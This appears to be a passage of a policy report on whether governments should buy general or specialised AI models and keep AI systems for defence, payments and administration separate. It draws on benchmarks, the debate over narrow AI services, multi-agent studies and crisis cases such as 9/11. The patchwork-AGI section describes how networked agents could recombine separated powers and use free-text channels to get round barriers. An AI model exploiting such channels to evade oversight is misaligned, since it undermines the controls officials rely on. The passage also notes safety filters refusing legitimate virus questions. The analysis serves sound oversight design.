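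In practice, developers of general and specialized models also rarely face equal constraints. The developer of a general model can spread its training costs over customers worldwide, so it can usually afford a larger model and more data than a developer building a model for one ministry. Experiments are needed to determine whether this outweighs the specialized model's theoretical advantage.

### What specialisation adds to the same model

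The clearest experiments compare two versions of one model, because the versions have the same size and design. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared Gemma, a general model from Google with 27 billion parameters, with MedGemma, its medical version. Both models received the titles of 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, and were asked for the conclusions. They first had to rely on what they had learned in training, and in a separate condition they also received summaries of all the earlier studies. Three other AI models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

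| Model | Without the summaries | With the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (general) | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| MedGemma (specialised) | 2.17 | 2.72 |

Specialisation raised the score by 0.40 when the models had no sources. Giving the general model the summaries raised its score by 0.81, about twice as much. When both models had the summaries, the specialist's lead shrank to 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Medical training seems to have helped mainly with recall, which matters less when a model can look things up. A benefits office that already has the law and the claimant's file in searchable form would therefore probably gain more from connecting them to a general model than from buying a specialised one.

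Medical training also did not protect against bad sources. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the summaries, both models wrote fluent but false conclusions and scored about 1.

Specialisation can make a model worse at the vocabulary of its own field. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general Llama model of eight billion parameters with a version tuned on medical text. When choosing the definition of a medical term from five options, the general model was right 76.1% of the time and the medical one 74.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. When deciding whether a word in a health record was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, while guessing would have given 50%.

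The medical model got 368 questions wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had called an ordinary word jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun found that reducing the influence of a few internal components closed the gap, which showed that the model had not lost the relevant knowledge. Tuning had instead made it too ready to treat ordinary words as medical terms. The study covers one tuned model, so it shows only that a buyer cannot assume tuning will improve a model. A fraud detector tuned mostly on fraudulent claims might similarly flag honest claims as fraudulent.

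### Choosing between finished products

A government usually chooses between products from different makers rather than two versions of one model. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question requires the model to interpret experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science models averaged 25.0%.

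The difference between the averages is weak evidence about specialisation because, as Han and colleagues point out, the groups also differed in size, training and settings. All four science models came from one family, Intern-S, because few science models can handle the images. Several general models ran at their highest reasoning setting. Alibaba, whose researchers built the test, also makes some of the general models it tested.

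The best score in each group is more useful to a buyer than the average, because the buyer can choose the best model. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best science model scored 29.0%. A laboratory choosing among these products for this kind of work would pick a general one, whatever the cause of the gap, though that model would still give a wrong answer almost half the time.

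Specialists do better against general models of similar size. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a model for German tax law by adding new layers to an existing general model and training them largely on tax questions generated from real exam material. They tested it on 115 university exam questions, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | Score |
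|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | 671 | 39% |
| SteuerLLM (specialised) | 28 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 27 | 23% |
| SteuerLLM, open version | 28 | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | not public | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 (general) | 72 | 19% |

SteuerLLM beat 13 general models, including two that were more than twice its size. Wind and colleagues conclude that training on the right material matters more than size. The table partly supports this, but the largest model scored 11 percentage points higher than SteuerLLM. Most of the general models were also small or old, and the comparison included none of the leading ones of 2026. Some of SteuerLLM's lead may come from familiarity with examination questions, which a tax office does not need. The version that Wind and colleagues released openly did no better than the general model of about the same size.

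SteuerLLM is still a good result for an office that must run its model on its own machines, because DeepSeek-R1 has 24 times as many parameters and so needs far more hardware. McDermott and colleagues' theorem suggests this pattern, in which the specialist does better when size is limited and worse when the general model can be much larger.

A specialised product's lead can also be short. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on text that was about half financial. Within months, researchers reported that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests they tried, although not on picking out the names of people and companies. The comparison is now dated, and GPT-4 had far greater resources, but it shows that a specialised model a ministry commissions today may no longer be ahead when it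 is delivered.

### Images, tables and signals

Much government data is not text. Payments offices work with tables of transactions, and armed forces work with images and sensor readings. The evidence for specialised models is stronger for these data than for text, though it varies with the task.

In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) tested models that diagnose eye disease from images of the retina. RETFound, a specialised model with 303 million parameters, was first trained on retinal images. The main models compared with it had fewer than 30 million parameters and were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers then trained every model further on each diagnostic task, so the experiment compares the models as starting points for specialisation.

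In sorting retinal scans into eight categories, the best small model reached 97.96% accuracy and RETFound 97.29%. In grading swelling caused by diabetes, the scores were 99.24% and 99.06%, a negligible gap that amounts to about four images even across the whole dataset of 2,264. RETFound came first only in grading diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, with 71.15%. That task has five grades of severity, some of them rare, and the differences between them can be slight. These are each model's best scores on the data used to monitor training, so they probably overstate every model's accuracy. Special preparation seems worthwhile when a task depends on fine distinctions that models do not learn from everyday photographs.

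*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of structured data, including tables, networks and time series, and found no evidence that language models can generally replace programs designed for such data. Language models competed well in some settings, such as making predictions from a table with very few examples. But some of the strong results may come from memorization, because the models had probably seen the test data in training.

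Other results came from a part of the system that was not a language model. In one study that Rezaee cites, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. Without it, the systems forecast as well or better, and needed as little as a thousandth of the training and running time. In another, changing only how the text described a network moved a language model's accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. An office that monitors transactions for fraud should therefore include both a large language model and a conventional program designed for tables in its comparison.

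An office can also use a general model and specialised programs together. Recent work that Rezaee cites suggests that language models are often most useful when they direct specialised programs. A general model in the payments office could run the fraud detector and explain its findings to staff. The office can still be kept separate from other functions, provided the tools belong to it and cannot access any other function's data.

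### General models made from specialists

General and specialised models have become less distinct because developers now build one from the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to build V3.2, a general model released in December 2025. It first tuned specialists from a single base model for fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained the general model on examples the specialists produced. DeepSeek reported that the resulting model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further training almost eliminated the difference.

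A developer with enough data and money can give a general model much of a specialist model's skill. This makes it harder for a specialised product to keep its lead in fields where data is easy to obtain or generate, such as programming. Where the data is secret, as in much of military planning, an outside developer cannot easily copy the specialist. A government could distil its own specialists into one model, but its functions would then no longer have separately trained models, and any fault the specialists passed on would be present in every function.

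FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, combines specialist models without pooling their training data. Each data owner receives the same public model and trains an additional part, called an expert, on its own data. The public model stays fixed during this training so that experts trained separately will work together. The owners share only the finished experts, which are combined with the public model into a single model, and any owner can later withdraw its expert.

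The tests covered models of up to 37 billion parameters and 31 tasks. Adding the experts to the public model improved its performance by 41% on average. The combined model did slightly better than a comparable model trained on the pooled data using the same amount of computing, so keeping the data apart did not measurably hurt performance in this test. However, the private datasets were stand-ins, and real government records may be less well suited to the method.

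The complete FlexOlmo model would be an integrated system if every office used it, however carefully the owners had guarded their data. A government could instead give each office only the public part and that office's own expert. The offices would still share the public part's faults, as they do in any separation at the tuning level. They would also lose any skill the other experts would have contributed. A test could measure that loss by adding the experts one at a time.

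### Running a fair comparison

Most of the comparisons above would mislead a buyer because their dates, sizes, sources or tasks don't match. The following procedure avoids the most common mistakes.

1. Choose candidates that are available on the same date. Include the best general model, the best specialised one and, where possible, a tuned version of the general model. Comparing the general model with its tuned version measures what specialisation adds, while comparing the best products shows which to buy.

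2. Draw the tasks from the function's own closed cases. Use cases that the models cannot have seen in training, and include enough rare ones, since a general model is most likely to have missed those distinctions. Wind and colleagues' test had only four questions on value-added tax, too few to judge a model's grasp of it.

3. Set the same budget for each case, covering the computing and any staff time spent on checking. If the office must run the model on its own machines, apply that limit to every candidate. A small specialist may lose an unlimited contest and win the one that the office actually faces.

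4. Give every candidate the same documents and tools. When Han and colleagues let Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash search the web and run programs, its score rose from 36.6% to 45.5%. A test that gave such tools to only one candidate could easily reverse the result.

5. Have experts score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If another AI model does the scoring, check a sample of its marks against theirs. Count refusals separately from wrong answers. In the science test, safety filters stopped Anthropic's Claude models from answering some questions about viruses, and Han and colleagues marked these as wrong. For an office with legitimate work in that field, a refusal is a real failure, but a different supply agreement might remove it.

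6. Compare the models case by case, and weigh their mistakes by the harm they do.

The last step can change which model is chosen. Suppose a benefits office runs both models on 400 closed claims, and the general model decides 352 correctly and the specialised model 336. They differ on 56 claims, where the general model is right on 36 and the specialised model on 20. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so the general model is probably more accurate. Keng and Sun tested their two models the same way.

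With a smaller sample, the office might have missed the difference. In the medical study by Ha and colleagues, human judges scored only 20 conclusions and rated the specialist 0.43 points higher without sources, a gap that was not statistically significant. The AI judges scored all 81 conclusions and found a significant gap of 0.40.

The kinds of error also differ in cost. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs 500, including the appeal and the hardship to the claimant, and any other mistake costs 20.

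| Model | Wrong refusals | Other mistakes | Total cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 12 | 36 | 6,720 |
| Specialised | 4 | 60 | 3,200 |

The specialised model makes 16 more mistakes but does less than half the damage. If a wrong refusal cost only 50, the general model would be the better choice, with a total of 1,320 against 1,400. The office therefore has to agree on these costs before it sees the results, or its staff may choose figures that favour the model they already prefer.

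The office can then add the cost of mistakes to each side when it calculates S, so that it compares the cost of work of equal value. It will have to repeat the test as models change. Keeping the closed cases secret makes repeating it much cheaper, because the office can reuse them without worrying that a developer has trained on them.

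## Finding out whether the work can be divided between systems

A government may find a good model for each function and still do badly at work that involves several functions. Moving a brigade takes a plan, a payment and a check on reservists, and someone has to coordinate the three. Separate systems can do this well only if they pass each other enough information. Since 2019, researchers have argued about the broader question of whether many narrow AI systems could together do everything that a single general one could.

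### Drexler's case for narrow services

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the work can be divided between AI systems. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, advanced AI is a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a book, with limited time and resources.

People want AI to drive cars, prove theorems and care for patients, and none of these services needs every ability. New kinds of task will keep appearing, but AI can increasingly develop new services, so a collection of services can grow to cover them. The collection can also include a service that coordinates the others and gives users a single point of contact. Drexler concludes that such a collection would be as capable as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people usually imagine as a single agent able to do whatever a person can. Putting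 everything inside one agent would make the work of developing abilities and joining them together harder to see, without reducing it.

Drexler points to large organisations as evidence that work can be divided. Chemists, financial managers and mechanical engineers can train in parallel because their subjects depend little on one another, and the manager of a chemical plant needs only a small part of what each knows. Narrow parts can also make a broad system more reliable. A car that learned about people only from driving might not expect a child to run after a ball, because this is rare on roads. A separate component that had learned about people in many settings would have learned this from playgrounds.

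The argument supports specialisation more than it supports separation, because a service that coordinates all the others turns them into an integrated system. Drexler's claim that little information needs to pass between distant fields is more useful to a government. If it is true, a few narrow channels could carry most of the information that the functions need from each other. But the evidence from organisations is weak here, since people may divide work so strictly only because nobody can learn it all.

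### The critics

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Comments on CAIS* that powerful AI services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent. Three of his arguments bear on whether a government can divide its work between systems.

Many complex tasks do not divide into parts. To write the reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it while writing and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the reply. Judging how a hostile government will react to sanctions is probably a task of this kind.

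Even when a task can be divided, someone has to decide what each part does and how the parts communicate. Ngo expects arrangements that people design, or even just understand, to do much worse than ones that a system learns in training. This is a problem for separation, because an auditor can check a channel only if people can understand the messages in it.

Ngo also argues that if many services need the same mental faculties, as most human tasks do, it is probably more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that can also pick up new tasks without retraining.

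Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, took a similar view in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah expected collections of services to come first, because they need less computing, and single agents to outperform them later at most tasks. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had already overtaken systems that people had built in stages. In later correspondence with Drexler, Shah granted that a modular system would cope better with unfamiliar situations, which is important for governments because their hardest decisions are often unlike anything in their records.

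The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems which only advise people will be less capable and less valuable than systems that act for themselves and learn from the results. This argument is about autonomy rather than breadth, so it also applies to an agent that works only on payments. But it does suggest that competition makes it harder to keep systems separate by having an official carry each request between them, because an organisation that wants faster results will be tempted to remove that step. Ngo expects the same pressure on any manager who cannot improve on an AI's advice, although Drexler doubts that competition will push people to hand over strategic decisions.

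### What language models settled

The critics were largely right about models. A single language model can now translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, tasks Drexler had expected separate specialised systems to do. After the release of GPT-4, Drexler wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened the argument that putting broad abilities in one system is too complicated. Drexler also found support for the services model in how easily developers adapt a general model to a narrow role and how many products combine several models.

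This outcome matters most for separation at the training level, where the system for each function would have to develop the shared faculties again. It matters much less for separate deployments, because three copies of one general model all have the same faculties, and a government can still stop them from sharing files or acting in each other's fields. Separate deployments could fail, however, if Ngo is right that much of the work can't be divided.

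Developers often divide work between copies of general models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a 2025 system in which one model plans a piece of research and hands parts of it to others. In Anthropic's own tests, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent running the lead model. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, but a single agent also uses more than a chat, so the increase over a single agent is smaller. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, much of the gain was associated with the number of tokens used, and the design suits parallel research better than closely connected work such as coding.

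### Single agents against teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent was a language model that repeatedly chose an action and reacted to the result. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and computing budget. The researchers tried four team designs: members working in isolation, members debating as equals, members under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two.

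| Work | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
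| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent read news and regulations, another read company filings, a third studied the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In the game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team gave the recipe and the stock check to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and used much of its budget on messages. Kim and colleagues rated the two kinds of work as almost equally complex, so complexity alone does not explain the difference. A thousand unrelated benefits claims are like the financial task, whereas a military campaign in which every payment depends on the last troop movement is closer to the game.

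Teams did much better when their members could communicate. Across all six kinds of work, teams whose members worked in isolation succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47% for single agents. The other three team designs succeeded between 45% and 48% of the time but needed far more turns of reasoning. A team with a coordinator averaged about 28 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, teams will become less useful as models improve on those in the study, which date from 2025. But the figure is only a rule of thumb. The office tasks are an exception, and the statistical support weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

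In a smaller experiment, *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models with about 70 billion parameters did sharply worse at algebra and formal logic once a team grew past its best size, while their philosophy scores held up better. Models with seven or eight billion parameters only got worse as the team grew. A government that hopes to save money with small models should therefore not count on combining them in teams to make up for their weaknesses.

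### Why messages lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether teams of agents do better than single agents only because they use more computing. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens and asked questions that require linking several facts. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room to reason. Its lead was small. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% across the models and tests, compared with 38% for the best team design.

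Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who holds the whole file could write the message and then decide exactly as its recipient would, so the best decision from the file is at least as good as the best decision from the message. For separate government systems, M stands for the recipient's own records plus whatever the other systems send.

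Losing information does harm only if it changes a decision. Suppose the defence system flags the owners of two equally large groups of bank accounts. Owners in the first group are 95% likely to be working for a hostile state, and owners in the second are 60% likely. The payments system may freeze an account only if the likelihood is at least 80%. If the defence system sends only the word "suspected", the payments system can't distinguish the groups, so it has to use the average of 77.5% and freezes nothing. If the message also includes the percentage, it can freeze the first group. If the threshold were 50%, the payments system would freeze both groups either way, so leaving out the percentage would do no harm.

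The theorem also assumes that the single agent makes full use of the information it has. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered files, and Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to catch up with single agents when this happens. An integrated system given the files of three ministries may miss a fact that a short message would have made obvious.

### Dividing up an asset freeze

Suppose a government decides to freeze a hostile state's assets (this example simplifies the law). The defence system has information on who works for the hostile state, the payments system can find and block accounts, and the administrative system holds benefits records and the company register.

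| What a system needs to learn | From | To | Kind of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, identity numbers and the strength of the evidence | Defence | Payments | Fixed form |
| The time at which to act | Defence | Payments | Fixed form |
| Every owner of a company, with the size of each share | Administration | Payments | Fixed form |
| The total amount blocked | Payments | Defence | Fixed form |
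| Which blocked accounts pay wages or buy medicine | Administration | Payments | Fixed form for known exemptions, discussion for new ones |
| Who really controls a company held through relatives and trusts | All three | All three | Open discussion |
| How the hostile state may retaliate, and what the freeze will do to domestic banks | All three | All three | Open discussion |

An exchange can use a fixed form if its designers can list the useful questions and possible answers before the task begins, but it needs open discussion if each answer changes what to ask next. For example, investigators tracing a hidden owner might start with a payment, which leads to a relative, whose travel then matters to defence. Nobody could have put all the questions that arise along the way on a form in advance.

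A badly designed form can make separation look worse than it is. Suppose the law covers any company in which people on the list together own more than half of the shares, but the payments system only checks whether each person owns more than half. If two people on the list own 30% each, both answers are no and the system misses the company. An integrated system would probably have added the shares together. The separate payments system could do the same if the form required every owner and share, as in the table, so this failure is a reason to improve the form rather than to integrate the systems.

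Officials can handle the open discussions, each using their own office's system to prepare. If forms are enough for 900 of 1,000 companies, and each of the other 100 takes three hours from an official in each of three offices, the discussions take 900 hours of officials' time. At $100 an hour, that costs $90,000, a small sum for a government. But the difficult companies may hold most of the money, because owners with more to lose have more reason to hide it, and a delay gives them time to move it.

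### Measuring what the barriers cost

None of these experiments measured separation as a government would practise it. They compared ways of organising a team, but none gave each member confidential records that it had to keep from the others. An assessor can measure the difference by running the same closed cases through three arrangements, with the same models and the same total computing:

1. One agent has the information and tools of every function.
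2. Three agents divide the work, but each can see everything and they can talk freely.
3. Three agents each see only their own function's information and exchange only the permitted forms.

Suppose the arrangements succeed in 80%, 84% and 74% of cases. Comparing the first with the third suggests that separation lowers the success rate by six percentage points. The true reduction is ten points, because a government without a separation could use the second arrangement. Dividing the labour raises the success rate by four points, and the barriers then lower it by ten.

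The assessor should then read the cases that the second arrangement got right and the third got wrong. If one more field on a form would have supplied the missing fact, the designers can add it and run the test again on new cases. Reusing the old cases would overstate how well the forms work, since the designers would have revised them with those answers in mind. If no form could have prevented a failure, the assessor should repeat the case with officials holding the discussions and count their time as part of the cost of separation.

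The forms in the third arrangement should have no free-text box, because the agents could use it to discuss anything and the arrangement would no longer test the barrier. A sample made up mostly of routine cases would also mislead, because routine work fits on forms and almost any separation would appear to do little harm. An assessor should sample more heavily from cases in which officials from different offices had to meet, then weight the results by how often such cases occur and how much is at stake in them.

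### General ability from a network of agents

Opening more channels between systems reduces the drawbacks of separating them, but it can also undo the separation. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe how general ability, which they call "patchwork AGI", could emerge from a network of narrower agents without anyone building a general system. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

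Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because cheap specialised agents are good enough for most tasks. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make these agents easier to connect by letting them use outside tools and work with one another. A better coordinating program could then make an existing network much more capable very quickly. Agents might also find and use one another's skills without a coordinator, and people might do narrow jobs for a network that sets its own goals.

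The paper does not demonstrate this hypothesis by experiment. Part of its case was that no single model came close to general ability in 2025, when most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Newer models can complete tasks of that length, which makes a patchwork less necessary for reaching general ability.

Separate government systems may still have broad skills, since each office may be running a copy of the same general model. Separation limits the information and permissions each system has, but a network can combine them again. Suppose a minister's office acquires an assistant that can request a list of a unit's soldiers from the defence system, what they owe from the payments system, and information about their families from the benefits system. Each request may be within the rules, yet the assistant can now do much of what an integrated system could, although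 no model has changed and nobody decided to integrate the systems.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper that Tomašev co-wrote, classifies networks of agents by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily activity crosses their boundaries. A government's separated systems start out as a designed network with few openings. Each useful new connection makes the network more like the spontaneous, open kind. Fixed forms slow this drift because a payment request with five fields leaves little room for other content, whereas agents could send each other a plan in free text. This is a reason for officials to handle open-ended discussions themselves, even when agents could do so faster.

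Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork by looking for tasks that a network regularly completes but no single member could, and for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. In a government with separate systems, one such sign would be the systems completing a task that needs defence files, benefits records and the power to make payments, without an official passing anything from one system to another.

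## Estimating the cost of separation in a crisis

On an ordinary day, a government loses little by having an official carry a request from one system to another. During an attack or a banking collapse, the same step can do far more harm because events move on while people wait. Separation can slow a response because information arrives late, no system has all the information, and someone has to obtain authority for the functions to act together.

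Suppose a hostile state quietly withdraws its money from a country before attacking it. The defence system detects signs of the attack, but an official takes an hour to clear the message for the payments office. The payments system has already flagged the withdrawals as possible fraud, and staff need two hours to connect the two records. Lawyers and ministers then take three hours to approve a freeze. The total delay is six hours, but a government with an integrated system might also wait three hours for its ministers, so only the delay beyond what that government would face should be attributed to separation.

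### Late warnings on 11 September 2001

All three kinds of delay occurred during the 11 September attacks, which the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, reconstructed almost minute by minute. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directed civil air traffic, while a separate military command controlled the fighter aircraft. The military had nine minutes' warning of the first hijacked plane and none of the other three.

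A controller in Boston realised at about 8:25 that hijackers had taken American Airlines Flight 11. FAA headquarters heard of a possible hijacking at 8:32 but did not ask for military help. Boston's managers then ignored the official procedure and called the military themselves, getting through at 8:38. The plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46, and military fighters took off at 8:53.

Nobody had all the information, because each of the four regional centres tracking the four planes had only part of it. Air defence staff learned by chance that American Airlines Flight 77 was missing, when they called about another plane at 9:34. Flight 77 struck the Pentagon less than four minutes later.

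The response to the fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, shows the delay caused by waiting for someone with authority to decide. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and were told that people far above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, FAA headquarters had still not decided. The plane crashed at 10:03, and headquarters never made the request.

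Separate AI systems would not necessarily be this slow. A fixed-form alert could have reached the military within seconds, so better channels can remove much of the delay in sharing information. The delay in getting authorization is harder to remove, even with an integrated system. Shooting down an airliner required an order from the president or the secretary of defense, and most governments would want to keep such a rule whatever AI they used.

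Some false information also travelled quickly that morning and did harm. At 9:21 the FAA told the military that Flight 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, although it had crashed 35 minutes earlier. Within two minutes a commander had ordered more fighters into the air to find it. They were about 150 miles away when Flight 77 hit the Pentagon, partly because a confused flight plan had sent them out over the ocean. An integrated system would have passed on the true warnings sooner, but it could have spread the false one to every function just as fast.

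### Records that nobody put together

The same agencies had also missed chances to find some of the hijackers earlier. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, lists ten missed opportunities in the 20 months before the attacks. Several concern Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, two of the hijackers, who had flown to Los Angeles in January 2000.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had come across the first names of both men. Its database held enough to work out Hazmi's full name, but the agency saw its job as answering requests, and nobody asked it to identify him. With the full name, the State Department would have found that Hazmi had a US visa, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and at almost the same time. The CIA knew about Mihdhar's visa but did not tell the FBI.

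*How to Do It?*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, blames a rule requiring officials to show a "need to know" before receiving information. Such a rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need each record. Fixed forms for passing information between AI systems have the same weakness.

This is the best evidence that separation can be dangerous, but it has limits. The Commission thought it unlikely that watchlisting the two men would have prevented the attacks by itself, because al Qaeda replaced operatives who could not enter the country. The same agencies had also shared information widely in December 1999, when arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border put everyone on alert, so separate agencies could work together when the danger was obvious. Finally, investigators studying a disaster will find the messages that did not get through, but they have no reason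 to look for the times a barrier stopped a false alarm or a leak.

The Commission wanted to connect the agencies without merging everything. Agencies would keep their own databases but make them searchable across agency lines, with rules on access and a record of every search. It also proposed a national centre that would plan joint operations and leave the agencies to carry them out, but warned that even this might concentrate too much power in one place. A government with separate AI systems could copy this arrangement. A defence analyst could search an index of payments records and request the details without the defence system gaining any power over payments, though too many such searches would undo the separation.

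### Freezing Russia's reserves in 2022

Separate departments can also act together quickly if they prepare. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the US government announced financial sanctions and, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022), paired them with limits on exports to Russia's military. Two days later, the United States and its allies promised to stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves of about $630 billion to support the rouble. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022) describes such measures as working alongside diplomacy and defence.

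Preparations had begun in November. In a passage reprinted in HotAir's *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022), the Washington Post reported that a planning group brought together the departments of defence, state, energy, the treasury and homeland security. The group ran two several-hour exercises and wrote a playbook for the first two weeks of an invasion, according to the Post's account in Political Wire's *White House Prepares Possible Response to Russia* (2022).

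The plan still left a gap between the announcement and the Treasury's order. On Saturday 26 February, an official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022) that the government had not yet settled how it would restrict the Russian central bank. The Treasury issued its order on Monday morning. Over the weekend, the bank tried to move assets to safety, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022). Announcing a joint action before every function is ready to carry it out gives the target time to respond.

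Much of the remaining delay came from outside the US government. Cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, required a European directive and a vote by SWIFT's board in Belgium. One AI system for the whole US government would not have removed those steps. By contrast, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) explains that the Treasury could act against Russia's central bank under an existing presidential order. Governments can shorten delays over authority by deciding in advance who may approve which joint actions.

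US officials said the months of planning let them act in days instead of weeks or months. But they had an interest in presenting the operation as a success, and there is no way to test how quickly an integrated government would have acted. The invasion was also unusually easy to prepare for, because Russian troops had gathered openly beforehand. Planning may help much less in a crisis that nobody expects, and the months officials spend on it are part of the cost of separation.

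### Merged information of little use

After 2001, the United States opened more than 70 fusion centres, offices where local, state and federal agencies pool information about terrorism and crime. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee called the centres' intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely", as quoted in The World's *Fusion data sharing centers are ineffective* (2016). According to Government Executive (2012), much of it had no connection with terrorism, and some came from sources that were already public. The Department of Homeland Security could not say how much it had spent on the centres since 2003, but the total was between $289 million and $1.4 billion.

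The department replied that the report was out of date and focused too narrowly on written intelligence, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. The investigators had reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports, which would not capture how working with federal officials helped local police. The ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* reports that the subcommittee's parent committee also denounced the findings and credited the centres with a significant role in recent terrorism cases.

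Poor training may explain much of the failure. ASIS International's *Problems at Fusion Centers Tied to Poor Training* (2012) reports that the department's staff at the centres had received at most five days' training in writing intelligence reports. The inquiry is therefore weak evidence that pooling information is useless, but better evidence that pooling does not help automatically. An assessor should ask which decision an integrated system would have changed in a past crisis, and when, rather than assume that it would have found the vital connection every time.

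### A pause that helped stop a crash

Waiting helped in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The crash began in the market for E-Minis, contracts on the future value of a leading share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a fund manager's program was selling E-Minis at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them, mostly to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster and the price fell further.

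At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause for the recovery. It has an interest in doing so, but an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports. The pause also did not prevent a second shortage of buyers, which developed in individual shares at about the same time.

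The trading programs belonged to different firms, but the shock still spread because each program reacted to prices and volumes that the others had produced. Separate government systems could create a similar loop. Suppose the payments system blocks more transfers whenever the defence system raises its alert level, and the defence system treats blocked transfers as a sign of attack. Each system's response would then intensify the other's, even though neither has access to the other's files. Requiring an official to approve each change would break the loop.

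The crash is better evidence for building in pauses than for separation, because an integrated system can have pauses too. It also suggests that the parts of a separated system need compatible rules. The chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in Euromoney's *FX comment*, said that differences between the exchanges' trading rules had made the disruption worse.

### Weighing delay against common failure

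A government can compare the cost of delay with the benefit of fewer common failures. Separation pays for itself if

n × h × c < (p₁ − p₂) × L

where n is the number of crises a year, h the extra hours of delay in each, c the cost of an hour, L the loss from a common failure, and p₁ and p₂ the yearly chances of one with an integrated system and with separate systems.

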